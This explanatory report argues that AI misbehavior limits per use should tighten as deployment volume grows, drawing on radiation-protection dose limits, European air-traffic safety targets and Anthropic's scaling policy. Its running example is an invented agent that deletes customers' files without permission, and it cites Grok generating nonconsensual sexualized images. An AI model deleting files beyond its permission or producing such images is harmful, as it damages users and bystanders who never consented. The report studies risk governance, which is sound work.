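# Misbehavior thresholds that tighten as deployment volume grows

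## Why an acceptable rate can stop being acceptable as use grows

A volume-dependent misbehavior threshold limits how often an AI model may misbehave per use. It falls as use rises, to keep the total number of incidents in a period, such as a year, under a fixed ceiling. Safety tests usually produce a rate, such as the percentage of prompts that got a harmful answer, which doesn't account for how many people will use the model. A model that misbehaves once in a million conversations causes about one incident a day at a million conversations a day, and about a thousand a day at a billion.

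Use of AI systems can multiply quickly. OpenAI's *1 million business customers* (2025), a company announcement from November, reported that use of its coding agent, Codex, had grown tenfold since August. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, running commands and changing files. By June 2026 Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, over six times as many as when its desktop app launched in February, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). If an agent's misbehavior rate stays the same while its use grows tenfold, the number of incidents also grows tenfold, and a test report from before the growth won't show this increase.

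### From a rate to a count, and back

An *episode* is one unit of use in which a model could misbehave: a conversation, for a chatbot, or a single delegated task, for an agent. The *misbehavior rate*, p, is the share of episodes in which a defined kind of misbehavior occurs. The *deployment volume*, N, is the number of episodes in a stated period. Multiplying them gives the *expected incidents* for that period:

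expected incidents = N × p

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) uses the same multiplication to estimate the number of failures in deployment from failure rates in repeated testing. Broadwater assumes that responses are independent and operating conditions stay fixed, and calls the result a first-order approximation.

The average count is N × p even if incidents are not independent, but clustering changes how much a given year's count can differ from that average. With 1,000 independent incidents expected, the count would nearly always be between 900 and 1,100. If one faulty update makes thousands of copies of an agent fail in the same week, the count could be far outside that range. The assumption that conditions stay fixed is more fragile, because p is an average over whatever people ask of the model, and a new group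 of users with different requests can change it even if the model stays the same.

The *risk budget*, B, is the greatest number of expected incidents that a developer or regulator accepts in the period for one kind of misbehavior. Staying within it means keeping N × p at or below B. Dividing both sides by N gives the *per-episode limit*, the highest misbehavior rate that the budget allows:

per-episode limit = B / N

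If the rate of misbehavior stays fixed, the total number of incidents grows in proportion to use. Keeping the total fixed means lowering the allowed rate in inverse proportion to use, so the limit halves when volume doubles and drops by about 9% when volume grows by 10%.

### An invented example: the agent that deletes files

Suppose a company sells an agent that organizes and edits files on its customers' computers, and the agent occasionally deletes a user's files without permission. This example and its figures are invented throughout this report. An episode is one task that a user gives the agent. The company accepts at most 1,000 expected incidents of unauthorized deletion a year, so B is 1,000.

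At 100 million tasks a year, the limit is 1,000 divided by 100 million, or 1 deletion in 100,000 tasks. At 1 billion tasks a year, it is 1 in a million. If the company measures its model at 4 deletions per million tasks, it should expect 400 deletions a year at the lower volume, which is within the budget of 1,000, and 4,000 at the higher volume, which is four times the budget.

The model goes from acceptable to unacceptable between those volumes. A model with a known rate p uses up the whole budget B at the *crossing volume*, B / p. Here that is 1,000 divided by 4 per million, or 250 million tasks a year.

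| Tasks per year (N) | Limit, per million tasks (B / N) | Expected incidents at 4 per million (N × p) | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10 | 400 | 40% |
| 250 million | 4 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 500 million | 2 | 2,000 | 200% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 4,000 | 400% |

An approval at launch that read "measured 4 per million, limit 10 per million, passed" would have been correct that day, but only until use passed the crossing volume of 250 million tasks a year, which the two rates alone do not show. Suppose use of the invented agent grew tenfold in three months, roughly the growth OpenAI announced for Codex in the autumn of 2025. At a steady compounding pace, it would go from 100 million to 250 million tasks a year in about five weeks. At 1 billion tasks a year, getting back within the budget would mean preventing three of every four deletions the model would cause at its current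 rate.

The company in the example knows its rate, but a real company may well not. In a test of 100,000 tasks, a model that deletes files 4 times per million would probably delete nothing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) explains that deployment often involves orders of magnitude more queries than evaluation, so testing can miss failures that appear in use, even when the test queries resemble the real ones. Developers now have better tools for this problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports forecasts, made before a model's release, of misbehavior rates in real traffic.

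Arithmetic alone doesn't justify keeping the total number of deletions fixed as use grows. At 4 deletions per million tasks, a customer who gives the agent ten tasks a week has about a 1 in 480 chance of losing files in a year, whether the company has 200,000 such customers or 2 million. The useful work grows along with the deletions, too. Considering only the risks and benefits to each customer therefore gives no reason to tighten the threshold. The argument for a fixed total has to start from those who deal with the combined losses, such as the staff who restore lost files or a regulator answerable for all the losses. It is stronger still when the harm falls on people who never chose to use the agent.

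### A real share and a real count

A very small percentage of ChatGPT's users can be a large number of people. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that "around 0.07% of users active in a given week" showed possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. The post didn't give the number of users, but earlier that month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put it at more than 800 million a week, as reported in Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI repeated that number in early November. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people in a week.

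Altman also said that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, and the same share of those users would be 70,000. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported a "collective" 1.2 billion weekly users, and the same share would be 840,000. Both figures assume that the October 2025 share also held two years earlier and one year later, which may well be false. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behavior changed, and that conversations this rare are hard to detect.

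The 0.07% describes users' apparent mental state, not how often the model misbehaved. A model may respond well to someone who shows signs of mania, and it can also respond badly to someone who doesn't. OpenAI reported on the model's conduct separately, and mostly in relative terms. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesired responses in challenging mental health conversations by 65% in recent production traffic, without giving the rate before or after. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, it scored the updated model as 92% compliant with the behavior it wanted, against 27% for the previous version. But it had chosen those conversations because they were hard, and it cautioned that error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic. Readers can therefore use the post to estimate how many people may have been in distress, but not to calculate N × p for bad responses.

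*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites the same disclosure as about 500,000 weekly users with risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. OpenAI had in fact counted suicide risk separately, with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent among 0.15% of weekly users. This mistake doesn't affect the paper's broader finding. Gomez and colleagues applied a set of criteria for deciding which incidents call for an international response to ten documented AI incidents, and found that assessing each incident by itself misses harm that builds up from many small cases. One of the ten is much closer to misbehavior in the sense used here. At its peak, the image generator of the chatbot Grok was producing approximately 6,700 sexualized images of people without their consent every hour. Gomez and colleagues judged that a single image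 might rate as low or middling on a severity scale, but that the millions together were severe.

### Three things to settle before B / N means anything

The rule needs a period, a defined misbehavior and a unit of use, because changing any of them changes the limit even if the model stays the same. Without a period, every model with a rate above zero will eventually exhaust a budget of 1,000 incidents, and 1,000 a month is twelve times as lenient as 1,000 a year. The definition of misbehavior can matter as much. Broadwater collected 9,000 responses from each of two models to 90 prompts on safety and security risks, then counted failures in several ways. When only harmful responses counted, Google's Gemma 3N E4B had 5,361 incidents per 100,000 responses and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had 1,262. Counting failures to refuse as well raised the figures to 19,504 and 1,715. Adding gibberish left Gemma's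 figure unchanged but raised GPT-OSS's to 7,821. Gemma's rate was therefore about four, eleven or two and a half times GPT-OSS's, depending on the definition. Broadwater chose risky prompts, so the absolute figures would be far too high for everyday use. The unit of use also changes the rate. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed signs of psychosis or mania.

The meaning of a unit can also change while its name stays the same, and agents make this likely. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, and the share who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold over the same period. Counting users would miss much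 of this growth in use. Counting tasks catches more of it but treats a two-minute job and an eight-hour one as equal, though the longer job gives an agent many more chances to delete the wrong file. For the invented agent, p per task would rise, and the company would have to either accept that or define its episode more finely, for instance as an hour of agent work. It could not switch units midyear and keep the old limit.

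### A proposal, with borrowed parts

A falling limit of this kind is a proposal drawn from other fields, not established practice in AI. Radiation protection limits dose, and air traffic safety uses accepted accident rates per flight hour, but AI developers' safety frameworks are organized differently. The closest published idea for AI may be the tolerance monitoring proposed by Gomez and colleagues. It is modeled on financial services, where firms compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when losses pass a set tolerance. They say that no AI framework had adopted the principle as of April 2026.

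The alarm Gomez and colleagues propose would respond to growth differently from a risk budget. They want it to go off when the rate, severity or distribution of a harm changes abnormally. If the invented agent keeps deleting files at 4 per million while its use grows tenfold, an alarm tied to the rate would not go off, even after 4,000 incidents. They also suggest reporting when a harm crosses a set threshold. That threshold could be a count, which would be close to a budget because someone would have written down a total.

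## Choosing the total to hold fixed

A developer that wants to hold a total fixed could cap either the incidents that any one customer suffers in a year or the incidents that all its customers suffer together. Growth in use affects the two caps differently. Radiation protection has long distinguished between these kinds of total, but its reasons apply only partly to AI, because deleted files are much easier to count than cancers that radiation may have caused.

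### A limit for each person, a sum for everyone

Most national radiation rules follow the advice of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists. *Dose limits*, a page in the commission's online guide ICRPaedia, recommends that a worker receive no more than 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year, averaged over five years, and no more than 50 mSv in any one year. A member of the public should normally receive no more than 1 mSv a year. The millisievert is a unit of *effective dose*, which weights the absorbed radiation by its type and by the organs it reaches, so that different kinds of exposure can be added together. Natural background radiation and medical treatment don't count toward the limits. All other regulated sources do, so a person who lives near two nuclear plants has one limit of 1 mSv for both combined.

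*Collective dose* is the sum of the doses that everyone in a population receives. A hundred workers at 10 mSv each have a collective dose of 1 person-sievert, and so do a thousand workers at 1 mSv each. *The Use of Dose Quantities in Radiological Protection* (Harrison, Balonov and colleagues, 2021) explains that collective dose, together with the distribution of individual doses, helps a plant's managers decide whether to expose a few workers more or many workers less. The ICRP currently sets dose limits only for individuals and treats collective dose as a tool for comparing options. A fixed ceiling on total AI incidents across a whole population therefore goes further than radiation protection does.

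The difference between the two totals is easy to see with the invented file agent. Suppose it has 200,000 customers who give it 500 tasks a year each, which makes 100 million tasks. The company's budget of 1,000 deletions a year for all customers together allows 10 deletions per million tasks. A cap for each customer of 0.005 expected deletions a year, or a 1 in 200 chance of losing files, gives the same limit, since 0.005 divided by 500 is also 10 per million. In general:

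limit from a per-person cap = cap per person / episodes per person

limit from a population total = total / (number of people × episodes per person)

The number of people appears only in the second formula.

| Change in use | Tasks per year | Limit from the per-person cap, per million tasks | Limit from the population total, per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | 10 | 10 |
| Ten times as many customers | 1 billion | 10 | 1 |
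| Ten times as many tasks per customer | 1 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 10 billion | 1 | 0.1 |

A company that adopts only the per-person cap can grow from 200,000 customers to 200 million without having to improve its model. But if its existing customers start using the agent for many more tasks, the threshold tightens as fast as it would under a cap on the population total.

The population total also has a weakness, because it doesn't limit the risk to any one person. Suppose 1% of the 200,000 customers account for half of the tasks. Each of these 2,000 people runs 25,000 tasks a year and, at 10 deletions per million tasks, should expect to lose files about once every four years. That is 50 times the per-person cap, yet the company is exactly on its budget of 1,000 deletions. Such users are plausible, given what Johnston and colleagues found about people who run several coding agents at once.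 Keeping the heaviest users within the per-person cap would require a limit of 0.2 deletions per million tasks. A company might reasonably decide that people who get so much work out of the agent can accept more risk, but it should make that decision knowingly, which it can't do by looking only at the total.

### Why radiation doses can be added

Adding doses across people makes sense only if equal doses carry equal risk. The *linear no-threshold* model assumes that every extra millisievert raises the chance of cancer by the same amount, even at the lowest doses. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) justifies summing doses by this assumption and puts the combined harm from cancer and heritable effects at around 5% per sievert. One millisievert then adds a risk of about 1 in 20,000.

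The collective dose is meaningful only if harm rises linearly with dose. If doses below 5 mSv did no harm, ten people who received 1 mSv each would run no risk, while one person who received 10 mSv would run some, although the collective dose is the same. Harrison and colleagues report that excess cancers rise roughly linearly with dose above about 50 to 100 mSv of gamma radiation, based mostly on evidence from survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan. At lower doses, the linear relationship is a prudent extrapolation.

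Calculating expected AI incidents doesn't require such an assumption about biology. If the misbehavior rate stays the same, the billionth task adds as many expected deletions as the first. A company can check this by counting incidents, at least for misbehavior that its customers notice.

### Three principles, and where a number comes from

Under the ICRP's principle of *limitation*, no individual's total dose from regulated sources may exceed the dose limit. The ICRP also has two other principles. *Justification* requires that any decision that changes people's exposure do more good than harm. *Optimization* requires keeping the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), taking economic and societal factors into account.

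The invented company needs all three. Justification is the decision to sell the agent. The budget of 1,000 is a limit. If the company had only that limit, it could start the year expecting 400 deletions, let the model get two and a half times worse, and still comply. A duty to optimize would require it to fix problems that are easy to fix, even with most of the budget left.

According to the Health Physics Society, an association of radiation safety professionals, the ICRP judged a lifetime dose of about 1 sievert tolerable for a worker and worked back to an annual average of 20 mSv. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead set its 1991 limit so that workers' risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death at work in industries without radiation, as the NRC explained in a proposed rule in 2026. Both bodies used scientific estimates of the risk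 per sievert, but they still had to judge how much risk was tolerable.

A developer could base the total on how many deletions people can repair. A budget of 1,000 deletions a year is about four per working day, which a small support team might be able to restore. The developer could also start from how often a human assistant doing the same filing would delete the wrong thing. This second method gives a rate, so a promise to be as careful as a person doesn't limit the total, which will still grow with use.

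### The warning against adding up trivial doses

The ICRP warns against using collective dose to calculate cancer deaths from trivial individual doses across a large population, and it calls adding very low doses over long periods inappropriate. If 50,000 workers receive 20 mSv each, for example, their collective dose is 1,000 person-sieverts, which would imply 50 deaths at a risk of 5% per sievert. A billion people who receive a thousandth of a millisievert each have the same collective dose, so the same multiplication gives 50 deaths, but the ICRP objects to this second calculation.

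Nobody could check the figure of 50 deaths. The NRC cites an estimate that 20% of Americans will die of solid cancers anyway. At that rate, a population of a billion would have 200 million such deaths, and no study could detect another 50. The NRC adds that at very low doses the margin of error includes no effect. The figure therefore comes from extending the straight line far below the doses at which anyone has observed harm.

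This objection is weak when the harm is deleted files. However small the chance of deletion per task, a customer affected by one loses the whole folder. The company also measured its rate by counting the same kind of event that it now predicts. If it expects 4,000 deletions from a billion tasks, it can check its logs and customer complaints, and it will soon find out if the true number is 400.

The warning does apply to harms that show up only as a slight rise in something that happens anyway. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but we can't tell from this how many of them would have been ill without the chatbot. Someone could assume that each conversation makes a crisis very slightly more likely, multiply by hundreds of millions of users, and announce how many crises the model had caused. That would repeat the billion-person calculation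 almost exactly. The same problem arises with answers that are a little too flattering, since each one may do no harm and nobody knows the combined effect of a thousand. Harrison and colleagues do allow rough estimates of health effects as a first step, such as deciding whether a proper study is worth doing, if the analyst compares them with background rates and accounts for the uncertainties. For diffuse harms from AI, a budget of exact counts would give false precision, and studying the affected population would be a better use of effort.

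Leaving minor harms out of the total also carries a risk. In 2006 NIRS, an American anti-nuclear campaign group, objected that the ICRP had no business judging which doses were trivial. It accused the ICRP of hypocrisy for making such judgments while finding the science too uncertain to predict cancers. That charge is not quite fair, since declining to predict deaths is different from declaring a dose harmless, but the underlying worry applies to AI. If a company excludes every minor incident from its count, those incidents can multiply without limit as deployment grows, and the count will not rise. Grok's sexualized images might have been excluded one by one in this way. It is more sensible to count every incident that is real and observable, even if it is small.

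### A dispute over when to stop

Optimization is now contested in the United States. An executive order of May 23, 2025 directed the NRC to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and ALARA. The Department of Energy dropped ALARA in January 2026 without adopting a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. On July 1, 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed removing ALARA from its own rules while keeping its dose limits. (Its limit for workers is 50 mSv a year because in 1991 it declined to adopt the ICRP's lower average of 20.) But the proposal would raise the limit for releases of radioactive effluent and simplify the process for permitting higher doses in specific circumstances, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA*.

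The commission kept the linear model, although the order had asked it to consider fixed limits instead. It concluded that science does not currently support a threshold below which radiation is categorically safe, according to Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm. The NRC cites an analysis of low-dose studies which found that such a threshold, if it exists, is no higher than 10 mSv. Public comment ran until August 31, 2026. In late July, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026) reported that the NRC expected to finalize its rules in the coming months. The change was still a proposal on August 27, according to *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026).

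The NRC complains that under ALARA nobody knew when to stop. Operators differed widely in how much they would spend to avoid a given dose, and "reasonable" had come to mean doing whatever was possible. The NRC wants to replace ALARA with set dose levels, each requiring stronger protective measures than the one below. This argument for a written number also supports a risk budget. A company with a budget of 1,000 deletions can tell an auditor when it has done enough, which it could not do if it had only promised to keep deletions reasonably rare. McDermott, however, worries that without ALARA doses might creep up toward the limits. A company with a budget and no duty to improve would likewise be tempted to let deletions rise toward its budget. It can have both a budget that defines what is unacceptable and a duty to make cheap improvements below that number.

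### One budget for each kind and severity

A single budget for all misbehavior would count a misnamed file the same as a wiped server. Radiation protection avoids this problem by multiplying doses by weighting factors before adding them, and by setting separate limits for harms that don't fit the sum. ICRPaedia lists annual limits for workers of 500 mSv for the skin and an average of 20 mSv for the lens of the eye, alongside the whole-body limit. The weights work because the doses they combine lead to comparable outcomes, mainly cancer. The outcomes of AI misbehavior, such as lost files, leaked medical records and bad advice to someone in a crisis, aren't comparable in this way.

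*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposed framework for judging whole AI deployments, divides failures into two groups. Some have a defensible price, such as a refund issued by mistake or an hour of wasted staff time. The framework multiplies each price by the failure's probability and subtracts the result from the value of the service. Other failures, such as a severe clinical error or the disclosure of sensitive personal data, can be ranked by severity but not priced. The framework leaves these out of the sum and sets a hard cap on the probability of each. Abbas and colleagues argue that adding a severity score to an amount of money would give a number with no meaningful unit.

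Their caps limit errors per request, though, so they don't tighten as volume grows. Under a fixed cap of one severe clinical error per million requests, a deployment that handles ten times as many requests can make ten times as many severe errors and still comply. Dividing a fixed total of allowed severe errors by the number of requests would give a cap that falls as volume grows.

Dividing misbehavior into severity classes can change which limit is reached first. Suppose that one in ten of the file agent's deletions is permanent because no backup exists. The company keeps its budget of 1,000 deletions of all kinds and adds a budget of 50 for permanent ones. At 4 deletions per million tasks, 0.4 per million are permanent. Total deletions still reach their budget at 250 million tasks a year, but permanent deletions reach theirs at 125 million. A company that tracked only the total would not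 notice the problem until volume had doubled from that point.

For classes where nobody has good data, assessors can work in orders of magnitude. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) borrow methods from nuclear power and aerospace. They ask assessors to place each risk in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, and to record their evidence and assumptions. Assessors could use such bands to decide which class an incident belongs to, but the bands are too coarse to show whether a developer is at 90% or 110% of a budget.

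For the most severe classes, the budget will have to be far below one incident a year. An agent that could disable a hospital's records system might get a budget of 0.001 incidents a year, which means roughly a one in a thousand chance of an incident in any given year. The threshold is calculated the same way, but the company can no longer check the budget by counting incidents and has to rely on evidence from its tests and safeguards.

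Separate budgets create a loophole. A company that allows 1,000 incidents in each of 20 classes of misbehavior allows 20,000 in total, and it can raise that total by splitting one class into two. So it should fix the list of classes before anyone starts counting, and when it splits a class, the parts should share the old budget.

### Should the total grow with the benefit?

A billion tasks presumably do about ten times as much good as 100 million, so if 1,000 deletions were acceptable for the smaller number, 10,000 at first seem acceptable for the larger. The NRC makes a similar argument about nuclear power. It says that overcautious use of ALARA may well have done society more harm, by holding back a useful technology, than the very low radiation doses could have.

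The reasoning assumes that each further deletion does as much harm as the one before, but later deletions often do more. A support team that can restore four customers' files each working day can handle 1,000 deletions a year. At 4,000 a year it gets 16 each working day, the queue keeps growing, and people who would have had their files back in an hour wait for weeks or never get them. Harm then grows faster than use, while the benefit grows only in proportion to use, so somewhere between the two volumes the company has a reason for a ceiling. That reason disappears if the company can use its larger revenue to hire four times as many people.

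Growth also lowers the cost of preventing each incident, provided the fix costs the same at any volume. Suppose an engineering fix costs $1 million a year and cuts the deletion rate from 4 to 2 per million tasks. At 100 million tasks a year, it prevents 200 deletions at $5,000 each. At a billion tasks, it prevents 2,000 at $500 each. A company that was right to skip the fix when it was small may be wrong to skip it later, even on cost-benefit grounds alone. This is a good argument for a threshold that tightens with use, and it doesn't depend on holding any total fixed. It doesn't apply to remedies such as having a person approve every deletion, because their cost rises with the number of tasks.

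A per-customer cap may be all a regulator should require when harm falls only on customers who understand the risk, because new customers do not change the risk to existing ones. However, the ICRP's principle of optimization calls for keeping down the number of people exposed as well as the dose each receives. A per-customer cap also does not cover bystanders. An agent that deletes files on a shared drive hurts colleagues who never used it, and the risk to those colleagues grows as more people use the agent.

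One compromise between a fixed total and a fixed rate is to let the budget grow more slowly than volume, for example with its square root. When use grows tenfold, a fixed total of 1,000 lowers the limit from 10 to 1 per million, while a fully proportional budget leaves it at 10. A square-root budget rises to about 3,160, which lowers the limit to roughly 3.2 per million. There is no mathematical reason to prefer the square root, but it lets the total rise while still requiring the model to improve.

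Any rule of this kind needs a measure of benefit that the developer cannot inflate. The number of tasks is a poor measure because agents can hand tasks to other agents, and a company could split one job into ten, which would raise its budget without helping anybody. Paid work that customers accepted would be harder to fake, but it would leave out a lot of benefit, such as what people get from free use.

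### Users who go elsewhere

A developer that runs out of budget and cannot improve its model in time has to turn work away, and that work may go to a worse model. Suppose customers want a billion tasks from the file agent, which still causes 4 deletions per million. The company reaches its budget of 1,000 deletions after 250 million tasks and stops. If the other 750 million tasks all go to a rival with 20 deletions per million, they cause 15,000 more, for a total of 16,000. That is four times the 4,000 deletions that would have occurred if the company had done all the work itself.

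If the rival's rate were 1 deletion per million tasks, the total would be 1,750, and turning people away would have been right. Whether the policy helps depends on the rival's rate and on how many tasks move to it. If all of them move, the policy increases total deletions whenever the rival's rate is above 4 per million. If only half move and the rest don't get done, the break-even rate is 8 per million. Some customers will go back to filing by hand, and they will sometimes delete the wrong folder too.

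Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes a related argument about far larger dangers in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. A rewrite in February 2026 separated what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that the risk from all developers together is what matters to society. If one careful developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The file agent's problem is somewhat different, because the file company is worried about where this year's tasks go rather than who leads the development of AI. In both cases, though, a limit on one developer can fail to limit the total.

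But every developer can make this argument. If ten companies each cause a tenth of the incidents, each can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would change little, and if all ten keep deploying for that reason, nobody is keeping to any total. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund accept that the collective-action problem is real but worry that dropping the earlier pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also point out that a company allowed to proceed whenever its marginal contribution is small has an incentive to argue that it is small even when it isn't.

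Anthropic has adopted some checks on using comparisons with other companies to justify risk. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. When it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on the comparison to justify going ahead, it must explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. A developer with a risk budget could adopt similar rules. It would report its own total in full, and anyone who wanted to exceed the budget because rivals are worse would have to give an estimate of the rivals' rate and of the share of users who would move. The estimate would often be rough, since companies rarely know each other's rates, but an outsider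 could at least challenge it.

### A total for one model, one company or the whole market

A budget for each model is the easiest to run and the easiest to evade. A company that spreads its traffic over two models gets two budgets, and one that releases five versions a year might claim five. A budget for the whole company prevents this, but it doesn't solve the problem that displacement exposes, because the total across companies still has no limit. Ten companies with budgets of 1,000 incidents each are allowed 10,000 in total, and an eleventh raises that to 11,000.

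Radiation protection handles a similar problem with two levels. The dose limit covers what a person receives from all regulated sources, while a lower *dose constraint* applies to a single source. The ICRP drew this distinction in a 2005 draft of its recommendations. The constraint is a planning tool, so designers should reject options that would exceed it. If the actual dose turns out higher, the ICRP wants an investigation but not necessarily regulatory action. By analogy, a regulator could set a total for the market and give each developer a smaller budget under it.

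Somebody then has to divide the total among the companies. Suppose a regulator allows 10,000 deletions a year from all file agents, and three companies, A, B and C, share a market of a billion tasks. Later a fourth company, D, enters with another billion tasks, and the other companies' volumes don't change.

| Company | Tasks per year | Equal shares, before D | Equal shares, after D | Shares by volume, before D | Shares by volume, after D |
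|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 million | 3.7 | 2.8 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 90 million | 37 | 28 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 10 million | 333 | 250 | 10 | 5 |
| D | 1 billion | – | 2.5 | – | 5 |

The figures in the four right-hand columns are limits in deletions per million tasks. Equal shares let a small company run a very bad model. C could delete files in one task out of every 3,000 and stay within its limit, which would harm its customers. A large company could also gain by splitting into several small ones. Shares by volume hold everyone to the same limit and remove the incentive to split. But C must then halve its deletion rate when D arrives, even though C has gained no customers. The same would happen if A doubled in size.

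A third way to divide the total is to let existing companies keep their shares and make newcomers buy part of those shares from them. This gives incumbents stability, but also a way to keep competitors out. Newcomers would at least have a reason to enter with a safer model, since they would need to buy less. With any of these methods, the regulator needs to know every company's volume, and all the companies need to count deletions the same way. The regulator also has to decide how much notice to give companies when their shares shrink, because a developer can't retrain a model in a week when a rival grows.

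A per-person cap at market level would help with the problem of the small, careless company. If no customer may face more than a 1 in 200 chance of losing files in a year, and each of C's customers runs 500 tasks a year, then C could cause no more than 10 deletions per million tasks, however large its share of the market total. For customers who use several agents, the cap would need to cover all of them combined, as the 1 mSv limit covers both nuclear plants.

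Anthropic says the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. Williams and Freund reply that, by this logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Until such a regulator exists, a company can still make part of its budget conditional on what its competitors do. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, if the company has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay development and deployment if necessary to do so. The file company could likewise publish a budget of 1,000 deletions a year that it will keep to whatever others do, and a budget of 500 that it will adopt once its main rivals accept the same limit per task.

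## Turning the total into a limit per episode

A company that has chosen its total must divide it by the number of episodes to get a limit per episode. If the limit has to hold next year, the company needs next year's number, which nobody knows yet. European air traffic authorities faced the same problem around 2000, when they decided that accidents must not increase as traffic grew. Their method is the closest working precedent for a limit that falls as use rises.

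### Europe's rule that accidents must not increase

*Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001) is a safety requirement for air traffic services from EUROCONTROL, the European Organisation for the Safety of Air Navigation. It sets a *target level of safety*, the highest accident rate that the authorities accept. For accidents to which air traffic management (ATM) directly contributes, the target is 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, or about one accident in 65 million flight hours. Air traffic management includes controllers, their procedures and their equipment, and its contribution is direct if the accident would not have happened without it.

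The figure came from a political promise in ATM 2000+, Europe's air traffic strategy at the time, that the number of accidents caused by air traffic management would not rise. EUROCONTROL's safety commission turned this promise into a rate in SRC Policy Document 1. It took accidents from 1988 to 1999, estimated that air traffic management had directly contributed to 2% of them, and divided the resulting yearly number by the traffic it expected in 2015. This is B / N, with the past accident count as the budget.

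EUROCONTROL's *A Method for States to Determine National ATM Safety Minima* (2004) showed how a country could repeat the calculation for itself. The method has five steps, illustrated here with an invented country that had one such accident in the 12 years to 1999 and 2 million flight hours in 2003.

1. Work out the yearly number of accidents with a direct contribution from air traffic management. One in 12 years is 0.083 a year.
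2. Forecast the flight hours in 2015. If traffic grows by 4.7% a year, 2 million hours become about 3.5 million.
3. Divide the first number by the second. The result is 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour.
4. Compare this with the European limit of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸. The invented country's figure is higher, so it must use the European one. A country whose own figure was lower could use either.
5. Decide on the national limit, which may be stricter than the method requires.

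At 1.55 × 10⁻⁸, the invented country could expect one accident in about 19 years. Some governments read the promise more strictly, to mean that accidents must not increase in any individual country. A country that took this view could not adopt the European limit if its own figure was lower.

The method fails for a country with no accidents on record, because its budget would be zero. EUROCONTROL suggested that such a country search international records and, if it still found nothing, adopt the European rate. For countries with no traffic forecast, it offered three growth scenarios of 2.5%, 3.6% and 4.7% a year, and preferred the highest unless national circumstances justified another. It also called for regular reviews, since the first data would be poor. EUROCONTROL offered all of this as guidance and did not make it mandatory or recommend it as best practice.

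EUROCONTROL's *Examples of Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, a draft method for navigation projects, gives the reason for preferring high growth. A limit based on high growth keeps the total down if growth is high and leaves a margin if growth is moderate. The forecast then was for growth of 2.4% to 5.3% a year, most likely 3.7%. EUROCONTROL cut the allowed rate by 5.3% each year from 2004 to 2015, which left 0.55 of the starting level. Dividing by the most likely growth would have left 0.67.

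### The traffic that didn't come

In *Safety Risk Assessment Process for multi-ANSP changes*, Brüggen compared the 2001 limit with a newer scheme that air traffic providers in central Europe had developed by about 2013. The new scheme was about four times less strict per flight. Brüggen attributed a factor of two to the old limit being based on traffic expectations that proved too high. The providers still held that accidents must not increase with traffic.

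Later forecasts were also lower. EUROCONTROL's *Draft Advisory Material for the Establishment of a Risk Classification Scheme* (2008) used growth rates that imply an increase of 34% to 55% from 2007 to 2018. The later scheme that Brüggen described allowed for only 16% over the same years, though the two forecasts may not cover exactly the same countries.

An error of this kind carries straight through to the number of incidents. If a system exactly meets its limit, then:

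expected incidents = budget × actual volume / forecast volume

If traffic is half the forecast, the system has to be twice as safe as the promise required, which costs airlines and governments money but hurts nobody. A system that meets its limit can still have twice the promised number of accidents if traffic is twice the forecast.

The 2008 draft proposed a limit of 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour for systems designed for 2020. It was stricter than the old limit because the number was lower and because it also counted accidents to which air traffic management had contributed only indirectly. The European Commission had asked for a tenfold improvement in safety by 2020. EUROCONTROL put the typical recent rate at about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so a tenfold cut gives roughly the proposed limit. The draft also proposed a review every year until 2013 and every five years after that.

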